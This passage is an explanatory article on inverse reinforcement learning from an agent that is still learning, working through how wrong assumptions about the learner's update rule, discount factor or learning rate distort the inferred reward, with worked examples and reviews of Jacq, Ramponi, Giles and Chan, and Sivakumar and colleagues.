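# Inferring an agent's rewards from its learning when the assumed learning rule is wrong

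## How can a reward be inferred by watching an agent learn?

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each thing the agent might do, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer sees the agent's behaviour and tries to infer the reward. Most work on IRL assumes the agent is an expert that has finished learning and acts nearly as well as it can. Since 2019, a few researchers have studied agents that are still learning. The observer then has to assume something about how the agent learns, and that assumption may be false.

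*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with two friends, Alice and Bob. Alice's grandfather teaches them a board game that neither of them knows, but he and Alice speak only Japanese and Bob speaks only French, so Bob watches. Alice loses at first, changes how she plays, and eventually beats her grandfather. The problem is whether Bob, the observer, can infer what the game rewards by watching Alice, the learner, and perhaps end up playing better than both of them.

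The usual formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s (positions on the board), a set of actions a (moves), the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of the next state (how the grandfather tends to reply), a reward r(s,a) (say +1 for a move that wins and −1 for one that loses), and a discount factor γ, at most 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next position depends only on the present position and move. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state. Its return J(π) is the average discounted total reward it collects, and the best policy is the one with the highest return. The value Q(s,a) is the return Alice can expect if she makes move a in position s and then follows her policy.

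Few agents pick the best action every time, so researchers often model an agent as choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). This is called a softmax or Boltzmann-rational model. When the temperature τ is near zero, the agent almost always takes the action with the highest value, and when τ is high, it chooses nearly at random. Many papers use the inverse temperature β = 1/τ instead.

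### Why a learner can give away more than an expert

Once Alice plays well, she no longer makes the bad openings, and Bob cannot tell whether they are ruinous or only a little worse than her favourite. Had he watched from the start, he would have seen her try them and then drop them. Jacq and colleagues point out that mistakes let an observer see "what must be avoided" as well as what to do. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, give the example of a driver learning a new circuit. An expert driver encounters few of the situations a car can get into, so someone who has watched only the expert does not learn what to do in the others.

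Giles and Chan (2020) quantify the idea with simulated agents in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. In their simplest case, an observer tries to infer whether an agent prefers apples or bananas. The agent has two actions, one that usually leads to an apple and one that usually leads to a banana, but with probability ε the outcomes swap. At ε = 0.5 the action has no influence on the fruit, so an expert who knows this chooses at random and reveals nothing. A learner who does not know this tries an action, sees which fruit it gets, and becomes more or less likely to repeat the action. That shift reveals its preference and is equally informative at every ε. When ε is small, the expert is more informative than the learner.

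The larger simulations also gave mixed results. In a small grid world, the observer got more information from the learner than from the expert when both chose quite randomly (β = 2), and less when their choices were more predictable (β = 10). In randomly generated decision processes, a single run of a value-learning agent gave less information than a single run of the expert. Over many runs of each, the learner gave more in total, because it kept reacting to new experiences while the expert kept following the same policy. In all these comparisons, the observer knew exactly how the simulated learner learned.

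Without some account of learning, the extra information misleads the observer. Giles and Chan also had an observer treat the grid-world learner as an expert. This observer started with 25 candidate rewards and gave the true one a 4% probability. After 181 runs, that probability was barely above 4%. Likewise, if Bob took Alice's first games for expert play, he would have to conclude that she wanted to lose.

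### The learning rule as a second unknown

What Bob sees is the joint product of Alice's reward and her way of learning:

behaviour sequence = rule(reward, history)

or, one step at a time, πₜ₊₁ = f(πₜ, r, hₜ), where πₜ is the learner's policy at step t, hₜ is its experience so far and f is the learning rule. Ramponi and colleagues write it in nearly this form, with the next policy's parameters as a function of the present ones and the reward. The learner's history contains states, actions and the rewards that followed. The observer's record has the states and actions only. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, have in mind a film recommender that watches someone still finding out which genres they enjoy: the viewer feels how good each film was, and the recommender sees only what they chose next.

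An observer who has chosen a learning rule can infer the reward by replaying the agent's learning under different candidate rewards. Giles and Chan do this one run at a time. For each candidate, the observer fills in the rewards the learner would have received, applies the assumed update, and predicts how the learner would act next. The observer then raises the probability of candidates under which the learner's actual actions were likely and lowers the probability of the others. Testing a long list of candidates takes a lot of computation, and much of the literature consists of shortcuts for particular choices of f.

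Jacq and colleagues named the setting in a 2019 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their slides mention watching an agent learn by reinforcement without access to its reward, and watching somebody train in an environment that the observer can hardly enter. They assumed that the learner makes soft policy improvements, so each new policy is the softmax of the old policy's values, which include a bonus for randomness. Under this assumption, two successive policies are enough to recover a reward. In the same year, Kubala, Konidaris and Greenwald published an extended abstract, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Learning Agent*, at RLDM, a conference on reinforcement learning and decision making. Ramponi and colleagues, who credited Jacq's group with the setting and knew of no other work on it, objected that many learning algorithms, and people, do not improve at every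 step. They assumed that the learner moves its policy along the gradient of its return, the direction in which the return rises fastest, and they found the reward by least squares. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) keeps the gradient assumption and also assumes that the steps are small and that the observer knows their size.

Each of these is a guess about f, and its update rule, learning rate or exploration scheme can be wrong. The observer's assumed rule is misspecified if it differs in any way from the one the learner follows.

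The update rule is the formula that turns the current policy or value estimates, plus the reward, into the next ones. Suppose Alice loses a game. She might lower her estimate of every move she made, which Giles and Chan call direct evaluation. Or she might judge each move by how good she thinks the resulting position is, as in Q-learning, so that a first loss initially lowers mainly her estimate of the last move. If she drops her opening after a single loss and Bob assumes Q-learning, he has to conclude that the opening itself loses points.

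The learning rate η scales each update. If Alice hardly changes her play after a loss, she may learn slowly and hate losing, or learn quickly and mind losing only a little.

The exploration scheme determines how a learner chooses actions it does not currently think are best. A softmax learner tries a move it rates as middling more often than one it rates as terrible. Another learner might pick a move at random in a fixed share of games, or keep returning to the move that puzzles it most until it understands that move. An observer who assumes softmax will mistake moves made out of curiosity for moves the learner likes.

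Once Bob has assumed a learning rule, he can adjust only the reward to fit Alice's games, so an error in the rule either makes the fit worse or distorts the inferred reward. He could try to infer the rule and the reward together, but different pairs of rule and reward can produce the same games.

### What stays hidden when the rule is right

Even an observer who knows the correct learning rule cannot always recover the reward exactly. The problem is severe when the observed agent is an expert. Jacq and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Several less trivial changes to a reward also leave the best policy unchanged.

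An observer can determine the scale of an agent's reward only by knowing the temperature τ or the learning rate η from another source. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, so the policies keep the same order. A softmax agent does react to the scale, but doubling both the reward and τ leaves its action probabilities unchanged. Similarly, a gradient learner's updates stay the same if the reward doubles and η halves. In a footnote to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi and colleagues explain that they normalise the true and recovered reward weights before comparing them.

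Adding a constant c to every reward is also harmless in a task that never ends, because it raises the return of every policy by the same amount, c/(1−γ). (In a game that ends, a bonus for every move would encourage longer games.) Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the sum of the rewards over actions in advance, since otherwise the distance between two rewards would have no definite value.

Reward shaping is less obvious. Take any function g that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

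r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + g(s) − γE[g(s′)],

where E[g(s′)] is the average of g over the states that may come next. Along any sequence of states the added terms cancel one another: what the agent pays on the way into a state it gets back in the next step, and only g of the starting state survives. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount. Jacq and colleagues prove that the soft learner's values shift in the same way. In each state every action gains the same g(s), and the softmax divides that common factor out. Hence a soft policy improvement under r′ is the same as one under r, and no sequence of such improvements can tell the two rewards apart. The rewards that their method recovers are correct only up to shaping.

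That may not matter as long as the environment stays the same. In a grid world, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer the learner's exact policies and the correct rule. An agent they trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the best possible, while the better of the learner's two policies scored 0.72. It can matter a great deal if the environment changes, because the cancellation depends on the transition probabilities. If the grandfather starts to answer differently, the best moves under a shaped reward may differ from the best moves under the true one.

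Shaping can be identified from some learners' behaviour, though. Giles and Chan built four rewards that differ only by shaping, so a softmax expert behaves identically under all of them. Their observer could not tell the rewards apart by watching the expert, but when it watched a direct-evaluation learner at β = 5, its probability for the true reward rose to 1. This is probably because the learner starts with every value at zero. Raising the value of every action in a state by the same amount does not affect an expert's behaviour, but it makes actions the learner has tried look better than those it has not. The rewards an observer can distinguish therefore also depend on the learning rule, and an observer that assumes the wrong rule may claim to distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour.

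### Scoring an inferred reward

To say how much harm a wrong rule does, one needs a measure of error, and the literature has three main kinds.

The most demanding measure is the distance between the true and inferred rewards, for instance the square root of their summed squared differences, after fixing the scale and the constant. Ramponi and colleagues report such a distance. A weaker measure is whether the same action is best in each state under both rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a graded version, the reward lost by acting on the observer's predicted best action. A third measure, used by Jacq and colleagues, is the return of a new agent trained on the inferred reward and scored on the true one. This measure is little affected by disagreement about states that hardly matter or that the new agent never reaches.

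All three require the true reward. Nobody has a real person's true reward to check against, so Giles and Chan used simulated learners, and most of the evidence on misspecification comes from simulations or theorems.

The measures can give very different results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one version of this with a learner that picks the same action every time. Its behaviour fits a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the rest, but it also fits equal rewards for all actions. An observer can always name a best action, but any rewards it infers will be far from at least one of these two possibilities.

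A wrong learning rule can also produce the same gap when the learner makes mistakes. Suppose Alice's game has three openings, and her average result depends only on which one she plays. Early on, she tries the edge once and the centre many times because she wants to understand why the centre keeps failing. She then settles on the corner. Bob assumes softmax exploration, so he infers that the centre is her second favourite.

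| Opening | True reward | Bob's inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1 | 1 |
| Edge | 0.9 | −1 |
| Centre | −1 | 0.9 |

Bob's reward correctly ranks the corner highest, so an agent trained on it plays the corner and earns 1, the most anyone can earn. But the distance between Bob's column and the true one is about 2.69, compared with 3.35 if the sign of every true reward were flipped. Bob has the edge and the centre in the wrong order, which can't result from multiplying the true rewards by a positive number or adding a constant. If the grandfather takes the corner first, Bob's agent will open in the centre and get −1, when the edge would have given it 0.9.

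## What happens when the assumed update rule is wrong?

An observer who assumes the wrong update rule can infer a reward that reverses the learner's preferences, even when the learner improves at every step. This is easiest to see in the method of Jacq and colleagues, which uses one formula to compute a reward from two successive policies. The formula is exact for a learner that makes soft policy improvements. Most of this section applies it to learners that update differently.

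### Inverting a soft policy improvement

Suppose Alice has been playing by policy π₁ and has just switched to π₂. If she made a soft policy improvement, she got there in two steps. First she worked out what each move is worth if she goes on playing by π₁ afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = Σₐ π₁(a|s) [Q(s,a) − τ ln π₁(a|s)]

Here V(s) is the value of being in position s, and −τ ln π₁(a|s) is the bonus for randomness, which is larger for moves she seldom makes. Then she set her new probabilities with a softmax,

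π₂(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities in position s add up to 1.

Bob wants to run this backwards. Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

τ ln π₂(a|s) = Q(s,a) − τ ln Z(s).

The left side is something Bob can observe. The right side is Alice's value for the move, minus a number that is the same for every move in that position. Reward shaping changes soft values in just this way, so Bob can treat τ ln π₂ as the soft value of a reward r̄ that differs from Alice's only by shaping, with g(s) = −τ ln Z(s). Soft values obey the first equation above. To get r̄, Bob therefore subtracts the discounted value of the next position:

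r̄(s,a) = τ ln π₂(a|s) − γE[Σₐ′ π₁(a′|s′) (τ ln π₂(a′|s′) − τ ln π₁(a′|s′))].

The sum is −τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π₁‖π₂) = Σ π₁ ln(π₁/π₂), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. That leaves the theorem:

r̄(s,a) = τ ln π₂(a|s) + τγE[KL(π₁‖π₂)].

(The proof that Jacq and colleagues print drops τ from the exponent, a slip that does not affect the result.)

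The first term is how highly Alice now rates the move, including whatever it leads to. The second term corrects that rating, because she made it assuming she would keep playing the old way, and her play has since improved. At each next position, she gains τKL(π₁‖π₂), including the bonus, by choosing her next move with π₂ instead of π₁. The formula adds that gain back, discounted by γ.

Bob needs to know both policies, τ, γ and how the grandfather tends to reply. If the environment is deterministic and Bob also knows that the reward depends only on the position, he can fit a reward of that form and remove the shaping. Jacq and colleagues did this in their grid world and recovered the true reward up to a small constant.

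Bob usually sees only moves, so he has to estimate each policy from the games, compute one r̄ for every update, and look for a single reward that fits them all, allowing each update its own shaping. This reduces accuracy even when the assumed rule is right. *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the formula to several agents that learn at the same time and tests it on two simulated agents in a three-by-three grid. Although the agents followed the assumed rule, the correlation between inferred and true rewards averaged only 0.54 for one pair of reward functions and 0.44 for another.

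### A wrong temperature and a wrong discount factor

Both terms of the formula are multiplied by the temperature τ, so if Bob assumes 0.7 and the truth is 0.3, his reward comes out 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times too large, and nothing else changes. Jacq and colleagues used these values in their grid-world tests, where they deliberately gave the observer the wrong temperature. The scale matters only if Bob trains a softmax agent on his reward at the true temperature, because that agent will choose less randomly than Alice would. If Alice's temperature falls as she gains experience, the scale differs from one update to the next, but each inferred reward is still proportional to hers, up to shaping.

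A wrong discount factor does more damage, because γ multiplies only the second term. Write γ̂ for Bob's assumption. His result differs from the correct one by

τ(γ̂ − γ)E[KL(π₁‖π₂)],

which varies from move to move, depending on how much Alice's play has just changed in the positions the move leads to. Suppose one opening leads to a position where Alice has gone from choosing evenly between two replies to choosing the better one 95% of the time. The divergence there is 0.83. With τ = 1, a true γ of 0.9 and an assumed γ̂ of 0.5, Bob's reward for that opening is 0.33 too low. Another opening, leading to a position where she plays as before, gets no such penalty. Bob has marked down the very opening Alice has just learned to exploit. Rescaling cannot repair this, and in general shaping can't either. The error shrinks as Alice's policy settles, because the divergence goes to zero.

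### A learner that moves only part of the way

Soft policy improvement is an odd model of learning because the new policy depends on the old one only through the values. Even if Alice had played the same opening in nine games out of ten for years, a single update would erase that habit.

Many algorithms keep some of it. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, studied a family of updates that can be written as

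π₂(a|s) ∝ π₁(a|s)^(1−w) · exp(wQ(s,a)/τ), with w = ητ/(1−γ).

The weight w runs from just above 0 to 1. Soft policy improvement is the case w = 1, and for any smaller w the old policy stays in the product. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) defines the step size differently, so that soft policy improvement appears only in the limit of an infinite η. Under that definition, a learner with a finite step always keeps some of its old policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) still uses Cen and colleagues' version. The family derives from natural policy gradient, a gradient method that measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change. Cen and colleagues note that one can view proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training agents, as a generalisation of natural policy gradient. Jacq and colleagues' own learners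 used PPO in the robot-control tasks.

The effect on the inferred reward is easiest to see in a problem with one state, no look-ahead and no bonus for randomness, where the update is

π₂(a) ∝ π₁(a) exp(ηr(a)).

Put this into the formula. With only one state, the divergence term is the same for all actions and drops out of any comparison. What remains, up to a constant, is

τ ln π₁(a) + τηr(a).

The first part of the inferred reward is the learner's old habit, and the second is the true reward on the wrong scale. The observer can't separate them because it assumes soft policy improvement, under which there would be no habit to separate.

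Take τ = 1 (the observer's assumption) and η = 0.5. Action A is truly better than action B by 1, but the learner starts out choosing A only 10% of the time. The log-odds of A against B begin at ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, and each update adds η × 1 = 0.5. The observer's inferred gap between A and B is simply the log-odds after the update. Over the first five updates it comes to

−1.70, −1.20, −0.70, −0.20, +0.30.

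For the first four updates, the observer infers that the learner prefers B, even though every update moves the learner towards A. From the fifth update on, the observer correctly infers a preference for A, but the inferred gap keeps growing by 0.5 per update without limit. By the seventh update it is 1.30, which is more than the true gap, and by the twentieth it is 7.80.

The practical algorithm fits one reward to many updates, which delays the error but doesn't remove it. The separate shaping terms can't account for the habit, because a shaping term in this problem is the same for A and B. If every update counts equally, the fitted reward gap between A and B is the average of the gaps inferred from each update. It stays negative through the first seven updates and rises above the true value at the twelfth.

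The correct gap could have been recovered from the changes in the log-odds, which were 0.5 at every update, because 0.5 divided by η is 1. This learner's rewards determine how its policy changes, but the formula infers them from the policy's current log-odds. If the learner had started with equal probabilities for all actions, the formula would still have ranked the actions correctly, because the inferred gap after k updates would have been 0.5k, which has the right sign from the first update.

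The observer's error is less serious when the learner gets a bonus for randomness. Cen and colleagues prove that, in the one-state problem, the distance between the logs of the current and final policies shrinks at least as fast as (1 − τη)ᵗ after t updates. The final policy is the softmax of r/τ, as the observer's formula requires. With the same starting policy and τη = 0.5, the observer has the sign wrong only after the first update, and the inferred gap then approaches 1 from below. With τη = 0.05, the learner's initial preference outweighs the reward for 22 updates, so the observer has the sign wrong for that long. An observer who watches long enough therefore recovers from the error, but by then the learner is close to being an expert, which removes the main advantage of watching it learn.

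### A learner that follows the plain policy gradient

In plain policy gradient, the learner keeps a score θ(a) for each action, chooses by the softmax of the scores, and moves the scores along the gradient of its return. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the one-state update as

θ(a) ← θ(a) + ηπ(a)(r(a) − m),

where m is the average reward under the current policy. The difference from the previous learner is the factor π(a). An action the learner rarely takes hardly moves, however good it is.

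In the two-action example with η = 0.5, the first update now raises the log-odds of A by 0.09 instead of 0.5. The inferred gap is −2.11 after the first update and stays negative through the thirteenth. It crosses the true value of 1 at the nineteenth update and keeps growing, but more and more slowly because the learner seldom takes B by then.

The problem can be much worse with three actions. Mei and colleagues simulated rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 with η = 0.4. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the learner was close to the best policy after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the learner drifted towards the second-best action, and the probability of the best action fell at first. The learner took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action. While it favours that action over the best one, the formula also ranks that action higher.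 An observer would therefore infer different preferences from two learners with identical rewards and nearly identical starting points.

In the previous example, looking at changes in the scores kept the learner's habit from misleading the observer. That fails here because the changes are misleading too. In the first update from the bad start, the second-best action's score rises 4.4 times as much as the best action's, because the learner takes the second-best action five times as often. In a problem with many states, the update also scales with how often the learner visits each state. Preferences in a rarely visited state therefore stay near their starting point, and an observer using the formula mistakes them for what the learner wants.

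The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* builds these factors into its model. They matter in the paper's experiments, where the formula failed to recover the reward weights of a policy-gradient learner, as a later section describes. But the gradient method can go wrong in the opposite case, when the learner's steps do not shrink for rare actions, because an observer who assumes the factor π(a) will divide by it. Suppose the rewards are again 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the learner chooses the actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and its updated probabilities are proportional to π₁(a)exp(ηr(a)). The gradient observer then infers rewards of 0.67, 2.33 and −1.42, up to a constant. It puts the second-best action far ahead of the best one only because the learner rarely took it.

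### A learner that uses Q-learning

A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q̂(s,a) of the value of each action and updates it after taking that action. When there is only one state, it moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards the reward it has just received. Jacq and colleagues simulated a Q-learner that chooses actions by a softmax over its estimates. For such a learner, τ ln π₂(a) equals Q̂(a) plus a constant, so the formula returns the learner's current estimates, which the observer mistakes for the learner's rewards.

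Suppose the learner starts with the correct estimate for B, 0, and an estimate for A that is 3.20 too low, so that at first it chooses A 10% of the time, as in the running example. With η = 0.5, each try of A halves the error. The inferred gap is −0.60 after one try and +0.20 after two. But because the learner rarely chooses A at first, it takes about 13 choices on average to reach the second try.

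The table gives the inferred gap between A and B for each of these learners. The true gap is always 1, and the observer always applies the formula with τ = 1. The figures are calculated from the update rules, not measured in experiments.

| Learner's update rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
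| Partial update, no bonus for randomness | −1.70 | −1.20 | −0.70 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 7.80 |
| Partial update with bonus | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Plain policy gradient | −2.11 | −2.01 | −1.91 | −1.79 | −1.67 | 1.37 |
| Q-learning, counting tries of A only | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In a game with several moves, a Q-learner's first result changes mainly its estimate of the last move, whereas soft policy improvement assumes that the learner knows the full value of every move under its current play. Suppose one opening leads to a position with a winning move worth 1 and a neutral one worth 0, and another opening leads to a position where both moves are worth 0. Alice starts with all her estimates at zero and wins once. With η = 0.5, she now estimates the winning move's value at 0.5 but still rates the two openings equally. Bob, who assumes soft policy improvement,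 thinks she knows the value of the position the first opening leads to, so he concludes that she doesn't favour that opening because it carries a penalty. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, he infers a penalty of 0.225, up to shaping, when the true penalty is zero.

For a Q-learner, the inferred reward is, up to shaping, the true reward minus the average difference between what the learner will get from the action and what it expects. The error in the inferred reward vanishes as the learner's expectations become correct, but it is permanent for state-action pairs the learner never tries again.

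### Which features of a rule leak into the reward

The examples are cases of a single calculation. Whatever the learner's rule is, one can write its new policy as the softmax of some quantity F(s,a)/τ. Under soft policy improvement F is the soft value Q(s,a). Call the difference e(s,a) = F(s,a) − Q(s,a). Because the steps of the derivation are linear in F, the error in the inferred reward, up to shaping, is

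e(s,a) − γE[Σₐ′ π₁(a′|s′)e(s′,a′)].

If e is the same for every action in a state, the expression is a shaping term and does no harm. But if the rule treats actions in the same state differently for reasons other than their value, those differences end up in the inferred reward. They come from the old policy in the partial update, from the old policy and how often the learner takes an action or visits a state in the plain policy gradient, and from the starting estimates and the number of tries in Q-learning. The second half of the expression carries an error in one state back to the actions that lead there, so if Bob misjudges Alice's preferences in one position, he also misjudges the moves that lead to it.

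The formula relies only on how the learner updates, so it can hold whether or not the learner improves. In the setting of Caliskan and colleagues, all agents change their policies at once, so an update can leave an agent worse off, but the formula still holds. The partial updater improves at every step, yet the formula gets its preferences backwards. The objection to Jacq and colleagues' method that many learners do not improve steadily is therefore slightly misdirected. Caliskan and colleagues left other learning rules to future work but expected PPO to suit their method, since a PPO learner chooses at random and keeps its policy fixed while it gathers experience. Those features make it easier to estimate the policies, but they do not remove the habit that such a learner carries over from one policy to the next.

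A good fit to one update does not show that the assumed rule is right. For any two policies that give every action some probability, the formula produces a reward under which the second is a perfect soft policy improvement on the first. Caliskan and colleagues prove that if the learner makes soft policy improvements and the observer predicts the logarithms of the next policy's probabilities to within δ, the inferred reward is within δτ(1+γ) of the true one, up to shaping. This bound can fail if the learner uses another rule. In the two-action example, the reward inferred from the first update reproduces that update exactly, so δ is zero, but the inferred gap is off by 2.70. The observer can detect the mistake only by comparing several updates and finding that the inferred reward keeps changing.

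## What happens when the assumed learning rate is wrong?

Bob can have the right formula for Alice's updates and still be wrong about η, the size of each step. If he is wrong by the same factor throughout, he gets only the scale of her reward wrong. If the factor changes from one update to the next, or differs between good and bad experiences, he can rank the things she wants in the wrong order. He could instead infer η from her games along with her reward, but then very different rewards may fit the games equally well.

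### Least squares on policy changes

The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, which Ramponi and colleagues call LOGEL, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer knows how to compute:

r(s,a) = ω₁f₁(s,a) + ω₂f₂(s,a) + …

In Alice's game, f₁ might count the pieces a move captures and f₂ the corners it takes. Bob can count both, but he doesn't know the weights ω, which measure how much Alice cares about each.

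With such a reward, Alice's return is the same weighted sum of the discounted captures and corners she can expect over the whole game. The gradient of the return is then a weighted sum as well. Let θₜ be the parameters of her policy before update t. Let Gₜ be a matrix with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature, where each entry is how steeply the expected total of that feature rises as that parameter rises. A gradient learner changes its policy by

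Δₜ = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = ηₜGₜω.

Nothing in Gₜ depends on the reward, so Bob can work it out from Alice's policy and the way the game responds to her moves. If he also knows ηₜ, only ω is missing, and he looks for the weights that minimise the total squared error Σₜ‖Δₜ − ηₜGₜω‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

ω̂ = (Σₜ ηₜ²GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ Σₜ ηₜGₜᵀΔₜ.

This is ordinary linear regression, with ηₜGₜ as the predictors and the policy changes as the outcomes. The matrix is invertible if every combination of features affected at least one update. When it is singular or nearly singular, Ramponi and colleagues add a penalty λ‖ω‖² to the squared error, which adds λ to each diagonal entry and makes the matrix invertible.

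In practice Bob sees the learner's moves but not its parameters. Ramponi and colleagues first find, for each stage of learning, the policy that makes the learner's moves at that stage most likely, and then estimate Gₜ from the same games. They prove that the error in the weights shrinks as the number of games per stage grows. Watching more stages removes only part of the error, because Gₜ supplies the predictors in a regression, and noise in predictors biases the estimated weights as well as making them less precise.

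If Bob doesn't know the rates, he could search for the starting policy, weights and rates that together make all of Alice's moves most likely. Ramponi and colleagues reject this as impractical, because with m updates it means differentiating the return m times over. They alternate instead. The observer guesses the rates, computes ω̂ from them, and then holds the weights fixed and picks the best rate for each update separately:

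η̂ₜ = max(ε, (Gₜω̂)·Δₜ / ‖Gₜω̂‖²).

The fraction compares the actual policy change with the change that a rate of 1 would have produced, and ε is a small positive floor. The observer then recomputes the weights with the new rates and repeats both steps until the weights and rates stop changing. The rate formula breaks down when Gₜω̂ is zero. The published version of the paper notes that this happens when the learner is at a stationary point of its return.

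To guarantee that the procedure converges, Ramponi and colleagues assume that there is a unique best set of weights for any fixed learning rates, and a unique best set of rates for any fixed weights. This does not guarantee a single best pair of weights and rates. Their error bounds do not guarantee one either, since one bound treats the rates as known and the other covers a single update with η set to 1.

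### How a wrong rate changes the weights

Suppose Bob assumes rates η̂ₜ, the true rates are ηₜ, and he has everything else exactly right. Putting the true updates into the regression formula gives

ω̂ = (Σₜ η̂ₜ²GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ Σₜ (ηₜ/η̂ₜ) η̂ₜ²GₜᵀGₜ ω.

If the ratio ηₜ/η̂ₜ equals the same constant c at every update, it factors out and ω̂ = cω. The inferred weights are then wrong only in scale, and their ranking stays the same.

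If the ratio ηₜ/η̂ₜ varies, the error depends on which features each update involves. In the simplest case, each feature affects its own policy parameters. Bob's estimate of each weight is then the true weight multiplied by an average of this ratio, weighted towards the updates that involved that feature most. Features that Alice learns about at different times therefore get different multipliers. Suppose she wants two things equally, her rate falls as 1/t, and she learns about the first in updates 1 to 5 and the second in updates 6 to 10. If Bob assumes her rate stays at its initial value, the multipliers are 0.457 and 0.129, and he concludes that she wants the first thing three and a half times as much as the second.

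Wrong assumptions about learning rates can reverse the inferred ranking of an agent's rewards after only two updates. Alice's true weights are 1 for captures and 2 for corners. Her first update involves only positions where captures are at stake, and her second only positions where corners are. Her learning rate is 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second, perhaps because she was tired. Leaving out the other factors, her policy changes by 1 × 1 = 1 and then by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If Bob assumes both rates are 1, the regression gives him weights of (1, 0.5). He concludes that Alice cares twice as much about captures as about corners, when the reverse is true. His model fits both updates perfectly, so he has no reason to suspect that it is wrong.

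The error gets worse if the features overlap. Suppose the positions in the second update offer both a capture and a corner, so that one parameter raises both totals. Alice's policy now changes by 0.25 × (1 + 2) = 0.75. Bob already thinks a capture is worth 1 to her, so to explain this change he has to give corners a weight of −0.25. He concludes that she avoids corners, although she values them most.

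### Leaving the rates free

If Bob doesn't assume any rates, then in the first version of the example he knows only that η₁ω₁ = 1 and η₂ω₂ = 0.5. Any positive weights (a, b) fit perfectly with rates of 1/a and 0.5/b. Because rates are positive, Bob can still tell that Alice wants both captures and corners, but not which she wants more. In the overlapping version, he cannot even tell whether she likes corners.

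The alternating procedure does not reveal the problem. If Bob starts with equal rates, he gets weights of (1, 0.5), recomputes the rates, finds them still equal, and stops. If he starts with rates of 1 and 0.25, he gets weights of (1, 2) and also stops. The convergence condition holds because each calculation has a unique answer given the other's result, but the final weights depend entirely on his starting guess.

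The penalty that Ramponi and colleagues suggest for ill-conditioned regressions does not help. Suppose Bob starts from the correct rates and uses the penalised formula inside the alternation with λ = 0.01. In each round, the penalty makes the weights slightly too small, and the next calculation raises the rates to compensate. The lower rate rises proportionally faster, so the two rates become more nearly equal. By the twelfth round, Bob wrongly ranks captures above corners.

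Bob needs an update that involves both features through separate parameters. If Alice changes one parameter by η × 1 and another by η × 2 in the same update, the changes are in the ratio 1 to 2 whatever η is. One such update is enough. A series of partly overlapping updates can also work, if one links captures to corners, another links corners to something else, and so on. The grid world on which Ramponi and colleagues tested LOGEL has many more policy parameters than reward features, so most updates there probably link the features. A learner who practises one skill at a time gives an observer much less information. Joint inference of rule and reward also has more general limits, which are covered in a later section.

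### Assuming that the rate is known and small

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, by Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, makes two assumptions that serve very different purposes. The observer knows the learner's learning rate, and that rate is small.

Their observer groups the learner's successive trajectories (runs through the task) into bundles of 15 and fits one policy to each bundle, as if a single policy had produced it. It then trains a neural network to output rewards that, multiplied by the gradient of one fitted policy, match the change from that policy to the next. This matching condition does not include the learning rate η, so the network learns the reward multiplied by η and by the number of updates between bundles. Sivakumar and colleagues normalise the network's output before comparing it with the true reward, so the observer could be wrong about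 a constant η by a factor of a thousand without affecting the result. But if η falls during training, the same reward produces smaller policy changes later on. The network has to fit one reward to all these changes, so it will tend to understate the rewards that mattered late, as Bob does when he assumes a constant rate.

The learning rate η needs to be small because a large one changes the policy noticeably within a bundle, and the fitted policy is then an average that the learner never followed. Sivakumar and colleagues prove a bound on the mean squared difference between the fitted policy and the true one at the start of the bundle. One term of the bound shrinks as the bundle gets longer, because there are more data. Two other terms grow, and the larger of them is 4γ(B−1)d/(1−γ), where B is the number of trajectories in a bundle and d is the most that the policy changes in any state from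 one trajectory to the next. Their experiment used B = 15 and γ = 0.999, which makes this term about 56,000d. The mean squared difference can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if d is below about 1/56,000. Their learner had three actions and 5,000 trajectories. If it began by choosing evenly among the actions and ended by nearly always choosing one of them in some state, d must have been at least about 1/8,000, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

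The method still worked in a 7-by-7 grid with η = 0.00075, where an agent trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8 on average, against 57.5 for the original learner. Sivakumar and colleagues varied the bundle size and the structure of the fitted networks, but they did not try a larger or a changing rate, so we don't know how quickly the method fails when the rate is not small.

### Rates that differ within a single update

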